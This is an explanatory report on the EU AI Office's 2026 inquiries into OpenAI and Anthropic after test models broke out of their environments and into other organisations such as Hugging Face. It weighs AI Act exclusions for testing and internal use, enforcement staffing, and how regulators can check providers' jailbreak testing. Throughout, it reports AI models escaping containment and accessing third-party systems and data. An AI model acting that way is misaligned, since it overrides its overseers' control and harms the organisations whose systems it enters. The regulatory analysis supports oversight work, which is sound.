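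By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the office judged insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

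Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, it had not opened a formal investigation of either company.

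### Does the Act cover models under test?

The planned investigations may depend on two exclusions in Article 2 of the AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

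On a plain reading, Article 2(8) helps the companies, because the models broke into other organisations during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. According to Gori, people do not yet agree on what the AI Office can do about a model that its provider is still testing.

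The Commission told Soares that providers owe the duties for a model's whole life, from the main pre-training run until they take the model out of use. This position predates the 2026 incidents, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* described the same view in 2025. The Act's text gives it some support. Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, and Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a model's first release. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before release from the Act, both provisions would have little effect at that stage.

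The companies have a reasonable reply to this. The duty to test before release may arise only because the provider does eventually release the model. The Commission could then look back at how the provider tested a model it now sells, but it would have no hold over a model that the provider never sells. The strength of each side's case therefore depends on the model:

| Model that caused the incident | Argument that the Act applies | Main difficulty |
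|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market at the time of the test | Article 2(8) covers only activity before release | The company may argue that the test version, with safeguards off, was not the version on sale |
| Tested first and released later | The duties cover the whole lifecycle | Article 2(8) expressly excludes testing before release |
| Never released | Use inside the company may count as putting a system into service | The Act mostly regulates what companies put on the market |

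The last row may matter most for OpenAI. According to the company's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026) uses this case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* to argue that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

Pistillo had worked out the most detailed argument for that conclusion before any of these incidents:

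1. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union".
2. A model that a company connects to tools and other software becomes part of an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

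An internal model would therefore come under the Act once the company started using it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover weak AI systems that companies use internally but not the most capable ones.

This argument is persuasive for a model that a company's staff in Paris use every day, but weaker for a security test on American servers, which is hard to describe as use "in the Union". Pistillo points out that the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, but the output of a failed test may have no users there. Even under Pistillo's reading, testing before any deployment, including an internal one, arguably remains outside the Act. OpenAI could therefore accept the argument and still claim the exclusion, unless the research model was already doing other work in the company.

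Another law firm, Weil, takes a narrower view than Pistillo. It reads Recital 97 and the Commission's guidance as excluding models that a company uses only internally, provided they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. A model that breaks into another organisation and copies personal data might well fail the second condition. The companies could answer that the condition concerns a model's intended use, not accidents.

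The exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) looks like a weaker defence. It requires research to be the system's sole purpose, and Recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research differently from research aimed at products. Scientific research under REACH takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault. Tests of a model that the company plans to sell look much more like product research. By the same analogy, it would be hard to call a test "controlled" if the model reached other companies' servers.

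Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Size is a poor test of whether work is scientific research, because physicists at CERN do pure science on an enormous scale. Purpose is not conclusive either, because a company may later build a purely scientific finding into its products. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

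California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent wording.

The Commission may be able to investigate the two companies without establishing that the rules cover unreleased models. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies also sell models that the rules plainly cover. If they test those models on the same machines, with the same staff and contractors, the Commission can ask about the weaknesses that let the unreleased models escape. According to Constantin, Virkkunen has said that the AI Office's first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns a company's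 practices, whatever the status of any one model.

### Staff and technical capacity

A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This is nearly true of its legal powers but much less true of its staffing. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that enforcement began with a supervisory team of 36 officials and that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective for now and to rely on complaints.

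If the AI Office repeated the Code's 20-day test on 15 models a year, with five testers for each, it would need roughly 1,500 working days (15 × 20 × 5), or about seven full-time staff at 220 days each. A team of 36 has enough people for this, but it also has to read reports, handle incidents and deal with dozens of companies' answers, and few people can do what UK AISI's specialists do. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

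The AI Office can draw on outside help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is its Lead Scientific Adviser, and from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the office an alert about a model by a simple majority. With the support of a third of its members, or 20 people, it can also ask the office to request information from a provider, though the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The experts are advisers who serve for two years at a time, so they cannot replace permanent staff who test models every week.

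By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. These tests could give the Commission evidence about the two companies that is independent of their own documents.

### Reading documents and testing models

A regulator can learn from documents, without running a model, whether a provider met its deadlines, whether it raised a risk limit shortly before a launch, and whether its testers had enough time. The regulator can also compare accounts. For instance, OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face described warning signs from May and June that the company's first announcement had left out.

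Good-faith errors are harder to find this way. The threat of a fine for misleading answers would not have corrected Anthropic's July account of its incidents, because the company apparently believed that account. Anthropic added recklessness to its explanation only after further experiments on the model. A regulator with only the July document would probably have asked for better isolation, but not for changes to the model's training.

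Some incidents are never reported to the regulator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post". OpenAI did notify the AI Office of that incident, so the complaint fits the RubyGems attack better. Outside researchers made that attack public, and the office had no report of it.

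Documents are also weak evidence about jailbreaks, because a report can accurately describe every attack the testers tried and still omit one that works. In the worked example of Alder, a report based only on short prompts would have given a success rate of 1%, while long prompts succeeded 31% of the time. An official could discover this gap by asking which kinds of prompt the testers had used, but only if the official already knew that length mattered.

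Even a small team could check such a report. Attacks that succeed against one model often work on others, so the AI Office could keep a private collection of recent jailbreaks and try them on each new model. If many succeeded, the office would have grounds to doubt the provider's tests. If none did, it would know only that the model resists known attacks, and would still need skilled testers to look for new ones.
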